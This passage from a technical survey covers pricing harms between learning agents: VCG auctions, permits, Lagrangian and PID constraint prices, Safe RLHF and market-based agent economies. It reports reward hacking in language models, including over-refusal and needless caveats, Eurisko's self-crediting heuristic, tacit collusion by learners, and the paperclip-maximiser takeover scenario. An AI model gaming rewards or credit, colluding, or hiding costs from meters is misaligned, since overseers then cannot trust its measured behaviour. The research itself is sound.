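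Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, study a mechanism that has to learn as well. To calculate a bidder's Clarke payment, it must estimate how the auctions would have gone without that bidder, although it never runs them that way. An untruthful bidder can steer the market into a bad state, and many rounds may pass before the mechanism detects it. Leon and Etesami prove that, with high probability, their algorithm eventually becomes approximately efficient and truthful. But the proof assumes the market can move from any state to any other in one step, with at least some minimum probability. This assumption excludes irreversible damage, often the harm a designer most wants to prevent.

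### Prices, permits and bargains

An authority can also control harm without asking anyone for a valuation, either by setting a price per unit of harm or by capping the total and letting components trade permits. Suppose the server's operator issues ten permits, each for one unit of load. When A and B hold five each, one more unit is worth 2.5 to either, so permits trade at 2.5. This is the Pigouvian price, and nobody had to calculate it, but the operator had to know that ten was the right total. With 8 or 12 permits, G would be 72 instead of 75.

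When conditions change, a price can do better or worse than a cap. Suppose each unit of load starts to bring in 18 instead of 15, and the operator doesn't notice. The best loads are now 6 each, for a total of 108. A price of 2.5 leads to loads of 6.2 each and a total of 107.88, while a cap holds the loads at 5 each and the total at 105. The price does better here because the harm from an extra unit grows slowly. But the cap would do better if the server crashed at any combined load above 10, because the price would let the combined load reach 12.4.

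Ng and colleagues compare the two approaches in a simulation of two oil refineries, one of which emits twice as much as the other for the same output. With no charge, they run at full capacity and emit 302,664 tons of greenhouse gas a day. A price of $190 per ton, the paper's figure for the harm, reduces this to about 28,000 tons. The alternative caps emissions at 15,000 tons and sells the permits in five second-price auctions. If each refinery bids what the next batch is worth to it, they pay $11.2 million in total, or about $750 per ton. If the harm is $190 per ton, this cap is too tight, because the profit from fuel minus the harm is about $16.6 million a day under the cap, compared with $17.4 million under the price.

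The paper then replaces these simple bidders with reinforcement learners. When each learner's reward was its own profit, the average permit price settled at about $100. When the reward was their joint profit, the learners drove the price to zero without communicating, by taking turns bidding nothing. When each learner also lost reward for its rival's profit, the price hovered around $550.

The cap held in every case, but the permit price did not reliably show whether the permits went where they were most useful. In a sample run at a price of zero, the refineries divided the permits 9,000 to 6,000, as the simple bidders had, and produced the same 97 million litres of fuel. In a sample run with the rivalrous learners, one refinery bought every permit and total output was only 62 million litres.

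Permit trading derives from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the parties can reach an efficient outcome by themselves if someone holds a clear right to cause or prevent a harm and bargaining costs nothing. On the server, A's move from 5 to 6 is worth 1.5 to A and costs B 2.5, so both are better off if B pays A between 1.5 and 2.5 to stay at 5.

Coase's argument assumes that the parties know what they stand to gain and lose. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Two players repeatedly choose from a list of actions and learn the actions' average rewards by trial and error. The upstream player's action affects both players, while the downstream player's action affects only itself. Suppose the upstream player learns well enough that its average reward approaches the best it can get, and the action that is best for it is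 not best for the pair. Without payments, the pair's total loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the downstream player does.

Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer a payment for a particular action. The smallest payment that works equals the reward the upstream player gives up by taking that action. Their algorithm, BELGIC, finds this amount by binary search. It offers the same payment for a batch of rounds, counts how often the upstream player accepts, and raises or lowers the offer. After doing this for every action, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the downstream player's rewards minus the payments. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, but with a standard learning algorithm on each side, the proven bound on it halves only when the number of rounds increases about 16-fold. In a simulation with ten possible output levels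 and five million rounds, the upstream firm preferred a level of 5, while the best level for the pair was 8. With payments, the firm's choices converged on 8.

The result covers only two players, one of whom harms the other. With many victims, each could wait for the others to pay. Scheid and colleagues also cite a real case in which Danish waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less, but bargaining didn't produce the efficient outcome that Coase's argument predicts. The study of that case attributed this to strategic behaviour and bargaining costs as well as missing information, and BELGIC addresses only the missing information.

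### Collusion, computation and absent victims

VCG removes the incentive for one component to misreport alone, but two can gain by misreporting together. Suppose A and B both report that they don't slow each other down. The mechanism gives each of them a load of 7.5 and charges nothing, because neither appears to harm the other. Each keeps 28.1 instead of 18.75, while G falls from 75 to 56.25. A could do better still by reporting truthfully while B kept misreporting, so the collusion is unstable if each component learns only from its own payoff. A shared reward would remove A's incentive to defect, as it did for the refineries.

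Ng and colleagues adapt a collusion-proof alternative, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, in which agents compensate one another for the effects of their reports. A truthful agent is certain of a minimum expected payoff whatever the others do. Because these minimums add up to the best possible total, a colluding group has nothing to gain. But if the environment is unknown, the designer has to learn every agent's valuation function, which the reports were supposed to make unnecessary.

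VCG also takes a lot of computation, because with N agents it has to solve N + 1 optimisation problems, one with everybody present and one with each agent left out. A system of 100 learning components would need 101 optimisations at every step. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) uses VCG payments in its theory of an electricity market but does not propose them for operation, because of this computation and the risk of a deficit. An approximate solution takes less computation, but it undermines the proof that agents do best by reporting truthfully, because if the mechanism can miss the best outcome, an agent may get an outcome it prefers by lying.

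A victim who submits no report has no influence on the outcome. Suppose each unit of load on the server also causes an outside user a loss of 3. The best loads are then 4 each, for a total of 48 after the user's losses. The mechanism still chooses 5 each, for a total of 45, because it maximises only reported values. The designer could report on the user's behalf, but would first need to know the size of the harm. The refinery auctions have the same problem. No bidder suffers from the emissions, so the people who do are protected only by the cap, which an authority has to set.

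These conditions matter for the paper's most ambitious application, the paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips turns all available resources into them, with disastrous results for humanity. Ng and colleagues argue that a VCG mechanism would stop it because each further paperclip would bring the system less reward, while other agents would place a rising value on preventing the next one. Eventually their combined valuations would exceed the system's own, and the mechanism would halt production.

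The argument assumes that the system cannot tamper with its own reward and that no agent has a large advantage over the others. The mechanism adds up reported values, so an agent whose rewards are on a much larger scale can outweigh all the others combined. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism could not restrain a single dominant superintelligence and that, outside a platform built for the purpose, nothing would compel a powerful agent to make the payments.

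## Adjusting the price from measured results

A designer often knows how much harm to tolerate but not what to charge for it. For example, the server's operator may know that the machine runs well up to a total load of 10 without knowing how much each component's jobs slow down the other's. Permit trading can find a price that fits such a limit, but it requires a market. A feedback loop can instead adjust the price using only the measured load, raising the price when the load is above the limit and lowering it when the load is below. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) proposed a similar combination for pollution, in which an authority sets a standard and uses charges to reach it.

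### Turning a limit into a price

Reinforcement learning researchers describe this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d, on the expected total cost. The task is to find the policy π that will

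maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) is the expected total cost. The standard method combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a learned price. The learner changes its policy to increase the Lagrangian at the current price. The loop then updates the price, using a step size η:

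new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − d), or 0 if the result is negative

On the server, each component settles at a load of 6 − 0.4 × price, so the total is 12 − 0.8 × price. Suppose the price starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The first measured load is 12, which is 2 above the limit, so the price rises to 1. The load then falls to 11.2 and the price rises to 1.6, then to 1.96, and so on towards 2.5, the Pigouvian price. The operator finds this price without knowing either component's payoff.

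The step size determines whether the price settles. It also matters how quickly the components respond.

| Step size | Components respond at once | Components respond one round late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Price rises smoothly to 2.5 | Price overshoots to 2.8, then settles |
| 1.25 | Price reaches 2.5 in one round | Price cycles between 0 and 5 |
| 2 | Price overshoots, then settles | Price never settles |
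| 3 | Price never settles | Price never settles |

When the response is immediate, the loop diverges for any step size above 2.5, because each overshoot is larger than the last. The swings stop growing only when the price hits zero. When the response comes one round late, the loop diverges for any step size above 1.25.

### What the resting price measures

The price at which the loop settles is a shadow price, the gain in the objective from loosening the limit by one unit. To see why, write V(d) for the best reward under the limit d, and suppose that at the price λ the learner's best policy costs exactly d. No other policy has a higher value of reward minus λ times cost. If the limit rises to d + 1, the new best policy earns V(d + 1) and costs at most d + 1, so

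V(d + 1) − λ(d + 1) ≤ V(d) − λd

Loosening the limit by one unit therefore gains at most λ, and by the same argument, tightening it by one unit loses at least λ. For very small changes the two bounds coincide, so the gain per unit is λ.

The objective in this argument is the learner's own payoff, not G. At loads of 5 each, G is at its peak, so one more unit adds nothing to it, but that unit is still worth 2.5 to the component that runs it. A designer with a rough estimate of the harm one more unit does to the other component can check the limit by comparing the price with that harm. With a limit of 8, the price settles at 5 and the harm is only 2, so the limit is too tight. With a limit of 11, the price is 1.25 and the harm is 2.75, so the limit is too loose.

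In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that when the right price replaces the limit, the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best reward achievable under the limit. The proof requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy meets every limit with some margin. It also uses the fact that for any two policies, another policy achieves the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. For neural networks the equality is approximate, and the error shrinks as the network becomes able to represent more policies.

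Slater's condition also gives an upper bound on the resting price, which is how *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses it. If no policy can meet the limit, the price never settles. For example, if jobs from outside the loop put a load of 11 on the server, the price would rise every round, even after A and B had stopped running anything.

Paternain and colleagues argue that picking a price by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects a price to the cost of the policy it produces. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that results were highly sensitive to the multiplier.

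### Damping the swings

The multiplier update adds up past violations, so control engineers call it an integral controller. The sum keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the price is too high, and the cost falls too far.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms to the update, borrowed from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers common in industry:

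price = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

The price is again never negative. The proportional term shrinks as soon as the excess does. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is rising, even when the cost is below the limit, and is zero when the cost falls. The integral term is still necessary because the other two vanish when the cost settles at the limit.

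The effect appears on the server if A and B learn gradually, each taking one gradient step of size 0.1 after every price change. With only the integral term, K_I = 0.5, the price climbs to 3.66 and the load drops to 9.53 before they settle. Adding a proportional term, K_P = 1, lowers the peak price to 3.1 and keeps the load from falling below 9.93.

Stooke and colleagues ran their tests in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals and add to the cost when they touch hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With the plain update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. On one task for the four-legged robot, a proportional term of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200.

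Raising K_I also removed the oscillations, but at K_I = 0.1 the price jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the price stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high. In four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for every K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

The right price also depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the price has to rise tenfold to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

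### Methods since PID

PID control remains a standard comparison for newer methods, which mostly try to remove the need for tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID reduces oscillation but adds more settings to choose. Settings that suit one system can also destabilise another. On the server, K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.5 work well when the components learn gradually, but if the components respond fully and one round late, the price keeps swinging between about zero and more than 4.

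In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering. Their loop estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the price, and adjusts the price to cancel that drift. It also starts with a limit equal to the current cost and gradually tightens it. They compared the three updates on two robot tasks, with four learning algorithms each. Costs exceeded the limit during 55% to 81% of training with the plain update, 45% to 73% with PID and 29% to 71% with ADRC. The improvement was large for some pairings of task and algorithm and slight for others, and no method came close to staying within the limit throughout training.

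*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the highest allowed value whenever it is above. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth response, which can raise the price before the average cost reaches the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark of first-person visual tasks, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the cost limits. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than the human baseline's. The proof that the price and the policy settle requires that neither react too strongly to the other, a condition much like the restriction on the server's step size. The proof covers policies stored as tables, whereas the experiments used neural networks.

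Some designers set a separate price for each state, so that a robot's price is higher near a cliff than on open ground. A neural network then has to learn the prices, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this worsens the oscillation. The network may put a price on safe states that resemble dangerous ones. It may also lose the price it learned for a dangerous state when the policy stops visiting that state.

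### Separating helpfulness from harm

Developers of language models use the same loop to limit harmful answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score leaves the trade-off between helpfulness and harm implicit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. The language model maximises the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, and the loop adjusts the multiplier during training.

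Later methods keep the two scores but combine them differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes replacing the adjusted penalty with a fixed one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for having to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adjusts a multiplier during training, but its test used a model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

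The charge can also be based on an estimate of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training signal in a way the designer did not intend. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after RLHF and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. It splits this reward into features and flags those that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking, such as padding or needless caveats. The estimate of hacking is the flagged features' total contribution. In one of the paper's four methods, a multiplier rises when the estimate is above a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level, and falls when the estimate is below it. Another method subtracts the estimate at a fixed rate.

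| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Fixed penalty | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between training score and true reward | 1.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Answers both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 16% | 15% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

The adjusted multiplier did about as well as the fixed penalty, so its advantage is that nobody has to tune the penalty by hand. Beigi and colleagues state that hacking is guaranteed to stay below the ceiling once training converges, but the guarantee covers only their estimate of hacking. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, and an unanticipated kind of hacking may not raise the multiplier at all.

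Adjusting a price cannot make a system charge for a behaviour it doesn't already measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes which behaviours are charged for. During training, a language model periodically reads the outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to favour, and a judge applies them to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the results improved.

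### What the limit covers

The update rule itself gives a guarantee about averages. Each round adds η times the excess to the price, and the floor at zero can only push the price higher. After T rounds, therefore,

average excess ≤ (final price − starting price) ÷ (η × T)

If the price stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero or below, regardless of how the components learn. On the server, the price rises by 2.5 in total with a step size of 0.5, so the excesses add up to 5, an average of 0.05 per round over 100 rounds.

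All of that excess occurs during training, and in this example the load is above 10 in every round. A good average also doesn't guarantee a good final policy. When the components respond one round late and the step size is 1.25, the load cycles through 12, 12, 10, 8, 8, 10. The average is 10, but if training stops at the wrong round, the deployed components run at 12.

Even the correct fixed price may not select the right policy. Suppose a component can run a risky job, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or a safe job, with a reward of 5 and no cost, and the limit on average cost is 4. The best policy runs the risky job 40% of the time. At any price below 0.5 the component always prefers the risky job, and at any price above 0.5 it always prefers the safe one. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, so the price doesn't select the 40% mix. An adjusting price can switch the component back and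 forth so that its average cost meets the limit, even though none of the policies it follows along the way is the best one.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the learner a small bonus for randomness and shrinking the price slightly at every update. With the bonus, the share of risky jobs falls gradually as the price rises instead of jumping at 0.5. The shrinkage has a drawback. If the server's loop shrinks the price by 5% each round before adding the usual correction, the price settles at 2.22 and the load at 10.22. Tran and colleagues prove that the final policy comes close to the best one that meets the limit. Under the simplest conditions they consider, halving the permitted error takes about 64 times as many episodes, compared with about 16,000 times in an earlier analysis.

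A good final policy can still exceed the limit in individual episodes, because the limit applies to expected cost. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated swimming robot, final policies had violation rates of 28% and 38% with PID, and 14% and 12% with ADRC. For language models, the average cost can meet the limit even when one answer is seriously harmful. The cost function in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* can take negative values, so nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* cites HC-RLHF, a method that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee.

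The limit also applies only to the metered cost. With the faulty meter that registers half of each load, the reading never exceeds 6, so the price stays at zero and G stays at 72, below the 74.25 achieved with the fixed price of 2.5. A component that hides its load from the meter also lowers the price.

### When a fixed price is better

An adjusting price enforces a fixed limit once it has settled, and a fixed limit isn't always better than a fixed price. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman derived a rule for choosing between the two. Under this rule, which Weitzman (2019) restates in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, an authority should set a price if the marginal benefit of cutting pollution has a gentler slope than the marginal cost, and a quantity if the slope is steeper. On the server, the benefit of cutting load is the harm avoided, and the cost is the income the components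 give up.

When both loads rise by one unit, the harm from a further unit grows by 0.5, while its value to the component that runs it falls by 2.5. If the income per unit of load changes from 15 and the operator doesn't notice, a fixed price leaves the loads slightly off their best level, and a fixed limit leaves them five times as far off. The loss in G grows with the square of the error, so it is 25 times as large with the limit. This matches the earlier case, where the income per unit rose to 18 and G fell short of its maximum by 0.12 with the price and by 3 with the limit.

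An adjusting price acts like the fixed price at first and like the cap later. When the income rises to 18, the load initially moves close to its new best level. Because that load is above 10, the loop raises the price to 5.5, which brings the load back to 10. Unless a load above 10 would crash the server, the operator would do better to stop adjusting the price once it reached 2.5, or to refit the price to measured outcomes.

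## Passing payments between components of one system

In most of the loops so far, someone outside the components sets the charge: a designer with a formula, an auctioneer, or an operator who adjusts a price. In an internal economy, the components charge each other. A component pays for its turn to act and recovers the money only if another component pays at least as much to continue from where it stopped. A component that leaves the task in a worse state should receive less, so nobody has to assess the harm of a bad step.

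### The bucket brigade

In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began studying systems whose components pay one another. His classifier systems consist of many simple rules, each with a condition and an action. The rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*). Under a scheme called the bucket brigade, each rule that acts pays its bid to the rule that acted before it. A reward for the last rule in a chain therefore travels back towards the first, one payment at a time.

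Suppose a job on the server needs three components in turn. A fetcher finds a file, an extractor pulls figures out of it, and a writer produces the answer. Each starts with a wealth of 100 and bids a tenth of its wealth. Only the writer receives a reward, 20 per job. No component comes before the fetcher, so it pays its bid to the system.

On the first job everyone bids 10. The fetcher and the extractor each pay 10 and receive 10, while the writer pays 10 and receives 20. On the second job the writer bids 11, and the extractor makes its first profit.

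| Wealth | Fetcher | Extractor | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After job 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| After job 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| After job 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| Eventually | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The reward takes three jobs to reach the fetcher. Wealth stops changing when every component holds 200 and bids 20, the value of the finished job.

The same payments also pass losses backwards. If the extractor starts to garble its figures and the writer's reward drops to 10, the writer's wealth shrinks and its bids fall towards 10. The extractor, still paying 20, then loses money. Once the extractor's own bids fall, the fetcher loses money too, although it did not cause the problem. And because the writer's bid in this simple version depends only on its wealth, a rival extractor that produced accurate figures would receive the same reduced payment as the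 faulty one. For the charge to fall on the right component, bids have to depend on the state of the work.

### Parasites and false credit

*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, describes another weakness of the bucket brigade. Parasites can gain wealth by activating useful procedures without contributing anything. Suppose the chain has settled at bids of 20, and a newcomer with a wealth of 100 starts to act between the extractor and the writer. It triggers the writer but leaves the figures unchanged. It pays the extractor 10 and collects 20 from the writer, so it gains 10 on its first job at the extractor's expense. Its wealth climbs to 200, like everyone else's. From then on it breaks even and nothing removes it, so every job takes an extra step.

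This difficulty split the field. The Michigan school kept Holland's payments between individual rules, while the Pittsburgh school abandoned them and evolved whole sets of rules, selecting each set by its overall performance. Each rule in a set then receives, in effect, a team reward, which is a noisy measure of its own contribution.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, trace the failures of classifier systems partly to shared rewards. Many rules are active at once and usually split the system's reward, so a rule can gain by being active at the right moment even if it does harm. For example, if a third rule joins two that share a reward of 20 and lowers the total to 15, it receives 5, while the other two drop from 10 each to 5.

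They find the same lack of clear ownership in Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat whose heuristics (rules of thumb) searched for further heuristics. According to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, so the program used it more often. It exploited the record that Eurisko used to assign credit, without improving the search.

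### Property rights in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine closes these loopholes with three rules: everything has an owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. At each step the machine auctions ownership of the whole world, meaning the right to change the current state of the task and collect any reward. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, and then keeps any reward and the proceeds of the next auction. An owner that would rather not sell can outbid the others at no cost, because it pays itself.

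If agents accept only profitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the payment the system receives from outside. In the three-step chain, the writer can offer up to 20 for the extracted figures. The parasite would have to outbid the writer and then sell it the unchanged figures for at most 20, so it could not profit.

Full ownership also removes the external cost on the server, because an owner that runs both loads and collects all the income bears the slowdown itself. An owner that chooses the best loads and earns 75 can therefore outbid one that runs the loads at 6 and earns 72.

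In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum expects the price mechanism to make prices estimate future reward, to select the agent with the highest estimate to act next, and to admit a newcomer only if its expected payoff is higher than that of its direct competitors. In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, agents are short programs that begin as random code. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital out of their own wealth, and take about a tenth of the copies' profits. An agent is removed if its wealth falls below its starting capital. Every agent also pays a tiny tax on computing time, charged for each instruction it executes.

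Baum and Durdanovic trained the Hayek machine on Blocks World, a puzzle in which the learner copies a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time and is rewarded only at the end. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, with hundreds of agents acting in sequence. Neural-network and genetic-programming methods solved stacks of eight blocks at most. The Hayek agents in that run had a built-in instruction that counted correctly placed blocks, and so did the neural network when it reached eight. Without that instruction, the Hayek machine solved stacks of about 50. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, and over several runs it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in Rush Hour, a commercial game about moving cars out of a traffic jam.

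One solved Rush Hour puzzle shows the payments at work. Four agents took part, and the last of them won twice in a row.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Second agent | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Third agent | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | Fourth agent | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Fourth agent | 13.85 | 13 (the reward) | −0.85 |

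Bids rose as the solution came closer, and every agent that improved the position sold it for more than it had paid. The fourth agent slightly overestimated the reward and lost 0.74 overall, although it made a profit on other puzzles.

Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their own payment rules. When the machine picked the winner at random, giving higher bids better odds, outbidding others no longer guaranteed ownership. The system then never solved stacks of more than six blocks, even with the counting instruction. When new agents brought in money from outside, or a bug let agents create it, the agents learned to exploit the extra money and stopped cooperating on the task. When the computing tax was too high, money drained away and only more or less random agents remained. These controls are the best evidence that the payment rules matter, though the paper gives a figure only for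 the first.

The machine has two practical limits. First, agents need to see the whole state to value it. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* reduced this problem in a toy task by giving agents one bit of memory, which let them tell apart two places that looked the same. Second, only one agent can act at a time, because only one owns the world at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide market" that divides the world into separate goods, so that many agents can act at once. Their definition assumes that an agent's actions change only the goods it owns. The server violates this assumption because A's jobs slow down B's. Dividing up ownership there would bring back the external cost that single ownership removed.

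### Second-price auctions and duplicate components

Baum gave reasons to expect good behaviour from such a market but did not prove that learning bidders would serve the goal of the whole system. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a restricted case, in which each component can perform one fixed action and learns only how much to bid in each state.

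The correct bid is the component's Q-value, which is the system's total expected future reward if this component acts now and the best one acts at every later step. If all components bid their Q-values, the highest bidder is the best one to act, so the auctions produce the best policy for the whole system.

A second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, encourages such bids, because a component whose value for winning equals its Q-value does best by bidding it. But nobody knows the Q-values in advance. Chang and colleagues therefore let the market supply them:

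winner's payoff = reward now + (discounted) winning bid at the next step − runner-up's bid now

What winning now is worth to a component depends on what others will bid later. Truthful bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, so no component gains by deviating alone, but it may no longer be best if others bid untruthfully. If the task has a fixed last step, one can argue for truthful bids by reasoning backwards from that step, as with Ng and colleagues' mechanism.

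The payoff rule also creates money. Suppose the top two bids are 9 and 4. The winner pays 4, but the previous winner receives 9, so the rule has created 5. If the winner had bid 900, it would still have paid 4, but the previous winner would have received 900, making the previous step look hugely valuable. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, and it breaks Baum's rule that one agent's payment is another's income.

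Their remedy is to give every component a clone that can perform the same action. At the truthful equilibrium, a component and its clone value a turn equally and bid the same amount, so the top two bids match and the payments balance. Without clones, a component that values a turn at 1 can bid 100 while a rival that values it at 2 bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the rival won't pay 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Clones make it harder for learners to stay at this equilibrium, but they don't rule it out in theory, since one bid of 100 against several bids of 0 is still an equilibrium.

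The experiments support the remedy on small tasks. In one, the system had to walk along a chain of six positions to a reward of 0.8 at the far end. With no clones, components whose payments balanced learned to bid almost nothing, so the reward did not travel back along the chain. When components paid the second-highest bid but received the highest, their bids came close to the right values, but a bubble made the wrong direction win. The best version used clones and set both the payment and the receipt to the second-highest bid. In a navigation task, when the reward moved to a different goal, the cloned system adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills.

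### Economy of Minds

Chang and colleagues fix each agent's action and train it to bid. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse with language models. Its agents all run on the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, one of which sets when the agent wakes up and the other what it does. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a wealth that changes over time.

At each step, the agents whose wake-up conditions hold enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the previous winner, and collects any reward. (The first winner pays the house.) Over a task, each turn changes an agent's wealth by

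reward + next winner's bid − own bid

All agents pay rent from time to time, so an agent that never wins runs out of money. Agents with negative wealth go bankrupt, and the system replaces them in two ways. Exploitation makes a slightly altered copy of a rich agent, while exploration rewrites a failed agent's prompt to correct the failure.

When a newcomer first becomes eligible to act, its bid is fixed at the highest competing bid plus a small premium, so it wins that auction and is tested at least once. Qi and colleagues also tried bids proportional to wealth, bids chosen by the model and a single bid shared by everyone, but these fixed bids worked best. They connect this to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

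Although no agent changes its bid, selection can still bring bids close to value. Suppose winning in a certain situation is worth 20, counting both the reward and the next winner's payment. An agent that bids 21 loses 1 per win on average and eventually goes bankrupt. An agent that bids 15 makes a profit, but a good newcomer can enter at 16 and take its place, another can enter at 17, and so on until less than one premium of profit is left. The theorem states the result as

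best value − largest premium ≤ highest surviving bid ≤ best value

The theorem assumes that the situation recurs forever, that payoffs are bounded, that their distribution stays the same, and that a nearly best agent always has some chance of entering while bids are too low. The last two assumptions are hard to meet. An agent's payoff includes the next winner's bid, which changes whenever a newcomer replaces that winner. And assuming that a nearly best agent can enter means assuming that rewriting prompts will eventually produce one, which is much of what the system is supposed to achieve. The theorem also describes the long run, whereas Qi and colleagues trained on 100 mathematics problems and 30 finance tasks.

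*Economy of Minds* only loosely follows Baum's rule that money must be conserved. In the Hayek machine, a parent pays its child's starting capital, but newcomers in *Economy of Minds* receive theirs without a deduction from the parent's wealth. As a partial safeguard, when an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system restores the survivors' earlier wealth and replays the task, so no agent keeps what the bankrupt agent overpaid in that attempt.

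### How much the payments explain

Qi and colleagues report improvements in all five areas they tested, but several headline figures come from the best run.

| Task | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH), % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, one complete agent |
| Financial research, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, one complete agent |
| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 mean and 5.0 best, self-improving agents |
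| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

On MATH, the best run beat the published score of the same model working alone, but the average run fell 8 points short of it. The economy still improved greatly on its initial population, which scored 15.9 and consisted of a planner, an executor and a verifier that could each write only short outputs. In the fifth area, hardware accelerator design, the economy's average energy-delay product (energy use multiplied by running time) was 39.3, compared with 43.1 for one complete agent with the same model.

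The payments explain less of this than the paper's framing suggests. In the finance task, Qi and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. The mean fell from 52.5 to 48.0 without auctions, to 33.5 without exploitation and to 26.0 without exploration. The test set had only 20 tasks, so the loss from removing auctions is less than one task. Rewriting and copying prompts contributed far more.

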